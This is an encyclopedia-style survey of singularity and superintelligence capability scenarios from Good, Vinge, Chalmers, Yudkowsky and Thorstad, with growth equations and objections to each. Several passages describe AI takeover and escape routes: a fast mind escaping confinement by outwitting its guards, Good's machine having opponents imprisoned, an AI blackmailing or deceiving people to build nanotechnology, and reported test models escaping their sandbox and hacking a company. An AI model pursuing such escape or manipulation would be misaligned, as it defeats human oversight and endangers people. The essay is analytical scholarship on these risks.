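# What a superintelligent human-like mind could achieve: capability scenarios in writing on the technological singularity

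## The singularity, superintelligence and the scenarios written about them

The technological singularity is a point after which machines smarter than humans drive change, so that earlier models of the future stop working. Writers disagree about whether and when it will come and, since 2026, about whether it has already come. Many have also asked what such machines could do, including what they would invent, how many days or decades the work would take, and who would be in charge at the end. The best-known answers were written between 1965 and 2025. Some readers have concluded from them that people should build such machines quickly, and others that nobody should build them at all.

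### What "singularity" has meant

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. The word entered discussions of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between the two mathematicians about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human life as people knew it could not go on. The wording is Ulam's summary, not a quotation from von Neumann, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines. *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann's 1955 essay in Fortune, describes a "rapidly maturing crisis", but attributes it to the world having become too small and too badly organised for its technology.

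Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. According to a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a January 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He complained that a novelist who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

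Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea. Without it, Vinge thought, progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In von Neumann's version, as Ulam reports it, the old models fail because change is too fast, while in Vinge's they fail because people are no longer making the changes. Vinge told *Wired* in a 1995 interview, archived by Elon University, that the name fits because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken literally, that would rule out every scenario in this literature, including some of Vinge's own.

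The term acquired more meanings as it spread. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, a definition broad enough to cover almost any of them. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) had already counted nine. One nearly reverses the popular meaning by placing the singularity at the point when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. The main groups of meanings are accelerating change, a horizon past which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones.

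Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had drawn the same division in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He complained that the three ideas conflict in their strong versions, although their mild versions support one another. Someone who extends today's exponential curves to the year 2099, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil does, must assume that the world after superhuman AI is predictable, which believers in the horizon deny. They must also assume that progress continues at its old pace once machines do the research, which believers in the explosion deny.

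The strictest sense of the word is the mathematical one, in which something really does go to infinity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains it with a piece of arithmetic from an early article by Yudkowsky. Suppose that two years of research work double the speed of computers, and that AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, the next three:

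2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that this is physically impossible, and he uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion with or without a limit of this kind. A more practical weakness is that the sum works only if a doubling requires nothing but thinking. If each doubling also needs a new factory that takes a year to build, however fast its designers think, the doublings can't come more often than once a year. A step like this, which more thinking cannot shorten and which therefore sets the pace of the whole project, is called a bottleneck. Much of the argument over the later scenarios is about where the bottlenecks are.

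In 2026 several technology executives began to use the word "singularity" to describe the present. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects similar remarks from Elon Musk, from Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, and from the founders of the payments company Stripe, who dated the event to January 1st. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of "the foothills". Clark meant the moment when AI speeds science up to a pace that people struggle to follow. Vinge's essay requires a good deal more, and a person could accept Clark's claim while denying that any machine yet has a superhuman mind.

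### Superintelligence and its three forms

Such a mind is a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defines in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. It can be made of anything and need not be conscious. A chess program does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. Companies and the scientific community do work that no individual could do, but they do not qualify either, because they are not intellects and are worse than a person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

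Chalmers's definition is stricter and requires a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Both definitions assume that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which Chalmers admits is open to doubt.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on them, compares them to three ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

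The fast baker corresponds to speed superintelligence, a mind that does what a human mind does in far less time. Its subjective time, the time it experiences, equals clock time multiplied by its speed-up. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) describes a brain emulation, a copy of a human brain running on a computer, that could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times human speed. That is about right, since four hours of clock time would give it four and a half years of subjective time without sleep. At a million times human speed, it could do roughly nine centuries of thinking in one working day. The outside world would seem almost to stand still. A teacup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which would feel like a little over an hour at 10,000 times human speed (the paper has "several hours", which is too long for a fall from that height).

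Collective superintelligence is a large group of smaller minds working together. It does best at work that splits into parts, as in a bakery with a thousand bakers. Other tasks benefit less from extra minds. In the reading guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching together find it only a little sooner. Large organisations also react slowly. A company may spend months carefully planning where to place a shop employee, but if someone steals chewing gum, it responds no faster than the employee who notices.

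A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to reason about, because nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of thought by ten.

A scenario can begin with any of these and lead to the others, since a fast mind could use its time to design a better one, and a large group could do the same. Computers also offer all three kinds of improvement at once. Their components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and a program can be edited or copied with its skills intact. However, faster components do not necessarily make thinking faster by the same factor, so a scenario that infers one from the other needs further argument.

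### Why the scenarios start from a human-like mind

Most scenarios begin with a human-like mind, one that thinks broadly as people do. Engineers might copy such a mind from a brain, design it from scratch, or train it on human output, as they train today's language models on human writing. Chalmers defends the first route by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will behave intelligently. A mind that is human-like in this sense may still have motives unlike a person's.

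Writers start with a human-like mind because they can estimate what it would achieve. A novelist or an economist knows roughly what a good chemist achieves in a year, and can ask what ten thousand such chemists would achieve, or one with ten thousand years to work. The answer may be badly wrong, but a reader can see how the writer reached it and object to a particular step. Writers have no such baseline for an alien intellect. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. To predict its moves, you would have to play chess at its level. A weaker player could still have bet on it to win, but a scenario is supposed to describe how the win would happen.

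Novelists have also had difficulty depicting the singularity. The SF Encyclopedia notes that the characters in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* who keep their essential humanity watch it from outside. Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* skips over the period in which the singularity seems to have happened.

Vinge distinguished early on between "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind run at high speed, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He observed that most speculation assumed the weak sort, although the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong. If so, a scenario with a human-like mind is best read as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve, since a better mind with the same resources could presumably do whatever a very fast person could. But the better mind might not want the same things, or pursue them in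 a way that any of these stories describes.

### What a capability scenario is, and what it claims

A capability scenario is a step-by-step story or projection of what a superintelligence does and achieves. It usually has a set of starting abilities, a source of advantage over everybody else, a chain of steps and an end state. Chalmers lists what an intelligence explosion might bring, including a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and an end to the human race. Such a list is not yet a capability scenario because it gives outcomes without the steps leading to them.

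The thesis written in an afternoon is a very small example. The emulation has the abilities of a graduate student but works much faster, so it reads each book in a few seconds and finishes the thesis by evening. If the thesis were in biology and required keeping mice for two years, the same emulation would take two years to finish it. In most objections to the famous scenarios, the critic likewise accepts the premise of such a mind but disputes one of the steps that follow.

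How much such an objection matters depends on what the author was claiming, since the same story can be used to make quite different claims. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, often by a given date, and it can be proved wrong when that date passes. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. An early forecast of Yudkowsky's put the singularity in 2021, though he disowned it long before then. Vinge's window, 2005 to 2030, is still open. Each added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true. If a story needs five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 33 percent chance.

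Adding detail to a scenario meant as an illustration weakens it very little, if at all. The author picks one route among many to help readers picture the kind of thing that might happen, and does not expect events to follow it. Showing that one step would fail does little to undermine the illustration if a dozen others could replace that step. A better criticism is that the example is untypical, for instance because every route of that kind has the same bottleneck.

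A possibility proof is an attempt to show that nothing in nature prevents the end state. It needs only one route to that state, but every step of the route must be possible. "Proof" is a generous word, since hardly any author can check every step, and most of these arguments show only that nobody has yet found an obstacle. Even a good one leaves a lot open. Bostrom remarked that feasibility studies in computer hardware show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and do not show when.

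Sandberg's advice about mathematical models of the singularity also applies to the stories. They may be less useful for their predictions than for making authors state their assumptions, so that others can change one and see how the result changes.

### Where AI stood in December 2026, and the scenarios to come

By then, some of what the older scenarios imagined had happened. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems in mathematics. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had, without being told to, escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of material that would help them complete the test. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, were also doing office work, and the Nasdaq Economic Institute credited them with a 20 percent rise in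 one-person firms since 2025. But no AI had yet cured most diseases, taken control of a state or built molecular nanotechnology, the proposed machines that make products by placing individual molecules.

The scenarios begin with Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that designs its own better successor. In 1993, Vinge added a human-level mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario goes from a solved scientific theory to molecular nanotechnology in about a week. In Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI combines six abilities, including hacking and persuasion, until it can take control of the world. Sable, the fictional AI in a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, follows a similar course in a more recent setting. In the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 tale of the Omega Team, a small group turns an AI's work into money, then media, then political power. Dario Amodei,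 the head of Anthropic, argued in 2024 that AI could fit up to a century of medical progress into about ten years. *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and then build a robot economy. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* examines how far such a process could go with better software alone, and how much it would also depend on better chips and new factories to make them.

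## Good and Vinge: a machine that designs its successor and a mind that runs faster

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph of a paper about the brain, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and then turns to a theory of how groups of brain cells might produce thought. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that fits today's leading AI systems, which are artificial neural networks.

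### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains that people who quote the paragraph almost always drop this proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence. The proviso is strange because Good did not expect people to work out the controls for themselves,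 so they would have to trust the machine before they had any.

Good's step to "even better machines" has a small gap. A machine that designs better than people can improve on anything people could design, but Good's argument requires it to improve on itself. Chalmers closes the gap by supposing that people designed the first machine. The machine is then one of the things people could design, so its successor can surpass it. The argument would fail if people had copied a brain instead, because a more faithful copy of a brain isn't a cleverer brain. Chalmers compares this to biological reproduction, which also produces human-level intelligence but wouldn't produce geniuses if parents got better at it. He expects machine learning to be different, because engineers who had trained a human-level system could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

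Good also treats what the machine could do as what would happen. Chalmers adds the missing condition that nothing stops the machine from using its abilities, whether a disaster, a ban or its own unwillingness. Good (1962) had already considered unwillingness in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

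The weakest word in the paragraph is "unquestionably", because each machine might improve on the one before by less and less. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent improvement that leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded, those gains never produce a machine more than about 21 percent better than the one that started the process. If every generation gained a full 10 percent, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times better. Chalmers therefore needs what he calls the proportionality thesis to get an explosion. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he regards it as the argument's most crucial assumption.

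Good had a reason to expect the early steps to be large. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had dismissed the idea of building a machine only as clever as a person, because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good replied, in a passage that Barrat quotes, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. In 1962 he had placed the main difficulty at the level of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms took only about a million of them. An engineer who had reached the lizard could therefore reach the baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. This supposes that the engineering gap between an ordinary person and Newton is small, even if it looks large to other people.

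### What Good expected the machines to do

Good's ideas about what the machines could achieve come mostly from the 1962 essay. People would teach a machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had, and work on problems such as those of medicine "would make giant strides every month".

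The remark that such machines "could even make useful political and economic suggestions" is from the same page, but Good applies it only to machines that are properly "motivated", a condition that Barrat's quotation leaves out. The machines would need to make these suggestions to compensate for problems they had caused, since the end of disease would bring overpopulation and the robots they designed would put people out of work. Good thought people would listen if the suggestions were sensible and the machines came "clothed in impressive status-acquiring boxes". He wanted there eventually to be only one machine, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one, which he offered as a possible route to world government.

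This isn't yet a capability scenario, because Good names the outcomes but almost nothing that happens between the design of the larger machine and the end of disease. He came closer to one in 1970, when he explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. In that passage, reprinted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), the machine recommends its own operators, picking well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots and has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The machine needs people to take its advice, but apart from the robots it needs no new technology.

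Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that an "explosion" might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". He was gloomier by 1998. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

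### The mathematics of self-improvement

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how strongly present intelligence adds to the pace of further improvement. One equation covers the main possibilities:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here I is the level of intelligence, t is time and c is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent k matters most. Doubling intelligence multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^k.

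If k is below 1, intelligence keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If k is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the solution reaches infinity after a finite time, 1/((k−1)cI₀^(k−1)), where I₀ is the starting level. This is hyperbolic growth. The table compares three values of k when the first doubling takes two years.

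| | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling takes | 2.8 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Third doubling takes | 4 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Intelligence reaches 1,000 times its starting level after | 148 years | 20 years | just under 4 years |

Even with k at one half, the machines eventually reach that point, so k in this equation affects only how long they take. Modeling a ceiling like the 21 percent in Chalmers's example requires a different equation.

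The last column shows the speed explosion, in which every doubling takes two subjective years of work, so the calendar times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. With k = 2 and c = ¼, the equation also reaches infinity at four years. Chalmers adds a 10 percent gain in intelligence to each round, so on paper the machines become both infinitely fast and infinitely intelligent by the end of the fourth year. After twenty doublings they would run about a million times faster than at the start, and the twenty-first doubling would take a minute. It is hard to picture anyone designing, making and installing a new generation of chips in a minute, so the scenario becomes unbelievable well before the speed becomes infinite.

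In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) worked out a version that includes money. He imagined a community of computer scientists, part human and part machine, which grows as people buy more machines. The price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the community's size, and would halve every four years with only the human members at work. Under these assumptions, the community's growth rate rises with the square of its size, in effect k = 2. If the yearly budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to a tenth of the human community, the community would become infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, it would take about 21½ years, roughly twice as long.

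Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, remarking that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He settled for a community a hundred times as large as the human one. To show what it might achieve, he listed discoveries and inventions of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics and lasers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in one year. This assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries a hundred times as fast. In an afterthought, he guessed that a large machine would do even better, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than people can by talking.

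Nobody has measured k for an AI that improves itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this unknown the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much new thinking ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where the growth of the chain reaction depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced. (Yudkowsky also writes this factor as k, but it is a multiplier, not the exponent in the equation above.) The factor reached 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. Without that delay, the same factor would have doubled them every tenth of a second.

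Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below one. Many search problems require exponentially more computing for each step of progress, so an AI that invests an amount of work w might get back only the logarithm of w. A million units of work would return about 14, and reinvesting those 14 would add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above one, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", the factor is far above one. His evidence for this comes from human evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. That is some evidence that better brains did not become drastically harder to find. But those brains came from natural selection, so they are little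 guide to how much a brain gains when it redesigns itself.

### Thorstad's objection, and the replies to it

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are deeper and harder to fool. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold over that period, and companies made up the difference with more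 people and money. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would face it too.

Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a better measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. The length of the software tasks that AI systems can finish has since grown exponentially, so it is at least a candidate.

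Past acceleration is a poor guide to future growth. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is about eight billion.

Before Thorstad, Chalmers had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind. He answered that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10 percent the next time. He suggested that the difference between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies, more convincingly, that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that Turing's advantage was not simply intelligence, since many of his contemporaries may have been more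 intelligent without being able to design such a machine.

Two of Chalmers's other answers are stronger. The process only has to continue for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. And even if intelligence improves only a little, a large increase in speed would produce some of the same effects.

A defender could also use the chip figures as support. At one doubling every two years, hardware capacity grew about three million times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace grew eighteenfold. If machines had done the research and their effort had grown in step with the hardware, it would have easily outpaced the added difficulty, and k in the growth equation would be about 1.8. For k to fall below 1, three million times the hardware would have to yield less than eighteen times as much useful research. Thorstad's evidence from chess and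 weather prediction makes that less implausible than it sounds. Chip research also needs factories that cost billions and take time to build, which thinking cannot directly supply.

So an explosion is still possible even if ideas become harder to find, and Thorstad doesn't claim otherwise. He puts the burden of proof on people who predict sustained growth over many orders of magnitude, and they have not met it. He allows that diminishing productivity may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His objection is therefore weaker against a scenario that needs only many very good researchers than against one that needs a mind as far above us as we are above mice.

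### Vinge's fast mind

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's paragraph, including the proviso, and thinks that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argues that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge answers by asking readers to imagine being locked in their own homes, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He says that a reader in that position would surely find a way to escape over a period of years.

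The years are subjective. At a million times human speed, a subjective year lasts about 32 seconds of clock time, so if the escape takes ten years of thought, a little over five minutes pass for the masters. Vinge guesses that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 subjective years.

A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its guards would experience a ten-second wait for an answer as almost four months. It could plan each message with great care, but it would get no more replies to learn from than a slow prisoner would. Any trick that depends on how a particular guard reacts can go no faster than the guard, so the prisoner would not escape a million times sooner. Vinge may still be right about confinement, since one careless reply could be enough to let the prisoner out.

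### A better mind, not only a faster one

This fast-thinking prisoner has only weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would take more than speeding up a human-level mind. Vinge illustrates this with a dog, which would still think like a dog however fast its mind ran. He asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million-fold speed-up, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

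The comparison with dogs is a little unfair to fast humans. People, unlike dogs, write things down, and over several thousand years they have gone from the first farms to robots on Mars, with little evidence that the brain's genetic blueprint changed. A thousand years of human living does add up, but that progress took many generations of people, and a single fast mind might run out of new ideas. Vinge thought that a mind that never grew would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years, which would pass in a day or two at a million times human speed.

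Vinge noted that most speculation assumes the weak kind, but his own descriptions of the strong kind are brief. Strongly superhuman minds would share thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness might grow or shrink to fit the problem.

In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) counts a mind as significantly beyond the human only if nobody could get it by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. He therefore looks for a limit in human thinking that extra speed would not remove, and he finds one in philosophy. Adults, unlike infants and many animals, can tell how things seem from how things are. This allows them to form and test hypotheses, but also to suspect, as Descartes did, that everything they perceive might be an illusion. People who take this thought seriously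 come to see themselves as an inner subject cut off from an outer world, and then get stuck on questions that no experiment seems to settle, such as how consciousness relates to the brain.

Shanahan's "post-reflective" mind would still distinguish appearance from reality when it investigated the world, but it would see no metaphysical divide between subject and object. It would not need to solve the old problems about that divide or keep worrying about them. He finds hints of this state in Wittgenstein's later philosophy and in Zen Buddhism, and he thinks an AI without our biological heritage could attain it.

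It isn't obvious what a mind free from the mind–body problem would achieve that we couldn't. That freedom might make more difference to its motives, since a mind that didn't dread its own end would have one less reason to resist being switched off. Shanahan allows that a few people may have reached this condition too, yet he suggests it is perhaps the only meaningful idea we can form of a mind beyond the limits of human cognitive architecture. If he is right, scenario writers use weak superhumanity because they have little else to work with. They can calculate what a fast chemist would do in a given time, but nobody knows how to begin calculating what a mind of a better kind would do.

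### What waiting does to speed

The calculation for a fast mind has to include the time it spends waiting. Suppose that a share s of a project's time goes to waiting on the world, for instance for cells to grow or for a committee to meet, and that the rest is thinking. If thinking runs k times faster (k is now the speed-up, not the exponent in the growth equation), the waiting still takes s, and the thinking shrinks from 1−s to (1−s)/k. The whole project therefore runs

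1/(s + (1−s)/k)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large k becomes, the result stays below 1/s. Thorstad gives the same figure for computer programs, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a program can be sped up and the rest cannot, the program can run at most ten times faster.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
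|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |

If a ten-year project includes one year of waiting, a mind a hundred times faster than ours would do the nine years of thinking in 33 days and finish in about thirteen months. A mind a million times faster would do the thinking in less than five minutes but still have to wait the year, so it would finish only about a month sooner.

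A fast mind would have good reason to reduce the share of time spent waiting. It could run experiments side by side that people would have run in sequence, and replace some of them with simulation. Vinge observes that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and he expects faster simulations to bring another change of that size. But a simulation is limited by the knowledge that went into it, and the first experiments on something really new have to happen in the world. The share of waiting also depends on the kind of work, from a proof in pure mathematics, which may involve almost no waiting, to a study of how people age, which is mostly waiting. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay warned that some problems might hold up even a very high-quality artificial intelligence for a long time, giving psychical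 research as its example.

Waiting also changes the speed explosion. If a tenth of the two years behind each doubling is waiting that no one can shorten, every doubling takes at least 73 days, so speed can't become infinite in a finite time. Twenty doublings, enough for Vinge's million-fold speedup, would still take only about 7.6 years, or about 22 if half of each two years were waiting. A mind that fast would finish a project that was one-tenth waiting ten times sooner than people do.

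## Yudkowsky: from solved theory to new technology in a week

The obvious first project for a mind that thinks much faster than the world around it moves is to build tools that act as fast as it thinks. The best-known story of how that might happen comes from Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which was published two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). In the story, a mind that runs a million times faster than ours solves one theoretical problem, and about a week later it has molecular nanotechnology.

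### The week

Yudkowsky argues that a brain could work a million times faster without breaking any physical law, even at the same size and temperature. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about a two-millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. He sees a failure of imagination in the common objection that such a mind could still act only as fast as the human hands it relied on. He points out that molecules interact in trillionths of a second or less, and that a machine need not be as slow as a hand. He asks readers to imagine a human civilization locked in a box, able to touch the outside only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms.

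He then sketches one route, in which the mind solves the protein folding problem (working out the shape a protein will take) well enough to design molecules for particular jobs. It orders the molecules from commercial laboratories and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get somebody to put them together. They form a very crude machine that can take instructions. The mind uses this machine to build a better one and repeats the process until it reaches molecular nanotechnology.

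The week begins only when the mind becomes able to solve the folding problem, and waiting for suppliers and couriers probably takes up most of it. Yudkowsky equates the week to 19,500 years of subjective time. At 31.6 seconds per subjective year, it would be about 19,200 years. The difference arises because he rounded the subjective year to 31 seconds, and it doesn't affect the scenario.

Yudkowsky offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. He calls the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of" and says he might improve on it if he had 19,500 years. He compares the general method to breaking into a computer by combining several minor flaws. If one path is blocked, the intruder takes another.

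He also distinguishes three ways of imagining a superintelligence. People can picture it as a human genius who takes out patents and does well on the stock market, as a future civilization with inventions that would otherwise take us a century or a millennium, or as another species whose abilities would look to us as a gun looks to a wolf. Yudkowsky considers the genius much too tame. He thinks the species comparison is nearest to the truth, but nobody can make a detailed story out of it, so his one-week scenario uses the picture of a future civilization.

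By the end of the week, the mind has what Yudkowsky calls rapid infrastructure, a means of changing the outside world quickly and on a large scale. Events would then run at the mind's pace. An AI indifferent to people could take apart the solar system, including its inhabitants, who are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". A friendly one could program living cells and so eliminate disease in general, including cancer. Very small leads could also become decisive. Yudkowsky imagines one AI reaching nanotechnology six hours before another, which at a million times human speed is a lead of almost 700 years of thinking.

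### How much a mind could learn from very little

If each delivery takes three days, the mind can receive only two in a week. It has to get its designs almost right before testing anything, so the scenario also assumes that a good enough reasoner needs very little data. Yudkowsky argued for that claim in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

In the story, the average person is about as intelligent as our very bright people, and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and after a month and a half the changes have formed a grid of about four million bits. Another grid arrives ten years later, and then another. Scientists guess that the first grid is a flat picture of a world with five dimensions. The second shows them how things in that world move, and the third shows how the motion changes. By the fifth grid, the pictures look almost exactly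 as the scientists expect.

The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim creatures running the human world on a computer. The humans study the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet, and then go through the same steps as the fast mind in the chapter. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans, who represent the AI in the story. The speed-up is about 60 billion, some 60,000 times the one in the chapter, and a whole civilization does the thinking. So the story is a poor guide to what one mind could do in a week at a million times human speed.

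Its moral is that even Einstein made very inefficient use of evidence. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Three frames matter because one gives a position, two give a speed and three give an acceleration. If the apple is at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames a time Δt apart, its acceleration is

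(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/Δt²

The limit on what anyone can learn from data is very high. On average, each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A hundred well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about 10³⁰ equally likely ones. A single grid in the story has four million bits, though many are redundant.

Yudkowsky adds that a bit doesn't help answer a question it has no connection to, and this condition matters more than the story suggests. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by less than one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. A mind might think of relativity after watching the footage, but it could not use the footage to confirm that relativity was right. Likewise, a designer of molecular machines needs to know which of its hypotheses about particular molecules is true, not just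 have the true one among them.

Computing power is another limit. Yudkowsky's standard of perfect learning is Solomonoff induction, which considers every explanation that a computer program could express and gives the simpler ones more weight. No real computer can carry it out, and Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close. He is surely right that people are far from this standard too. Nobody knows how much closer than people a mind with finite hardware could get.

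A more modest version of the claim appears near the end of the story, when the humans read a few of the senders' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments than the senders had. A real AI would start in that position, with everything people have ever measured and published, and might find a great deal that the experimenters missed.

### Drexler's machines and Smalley's objections

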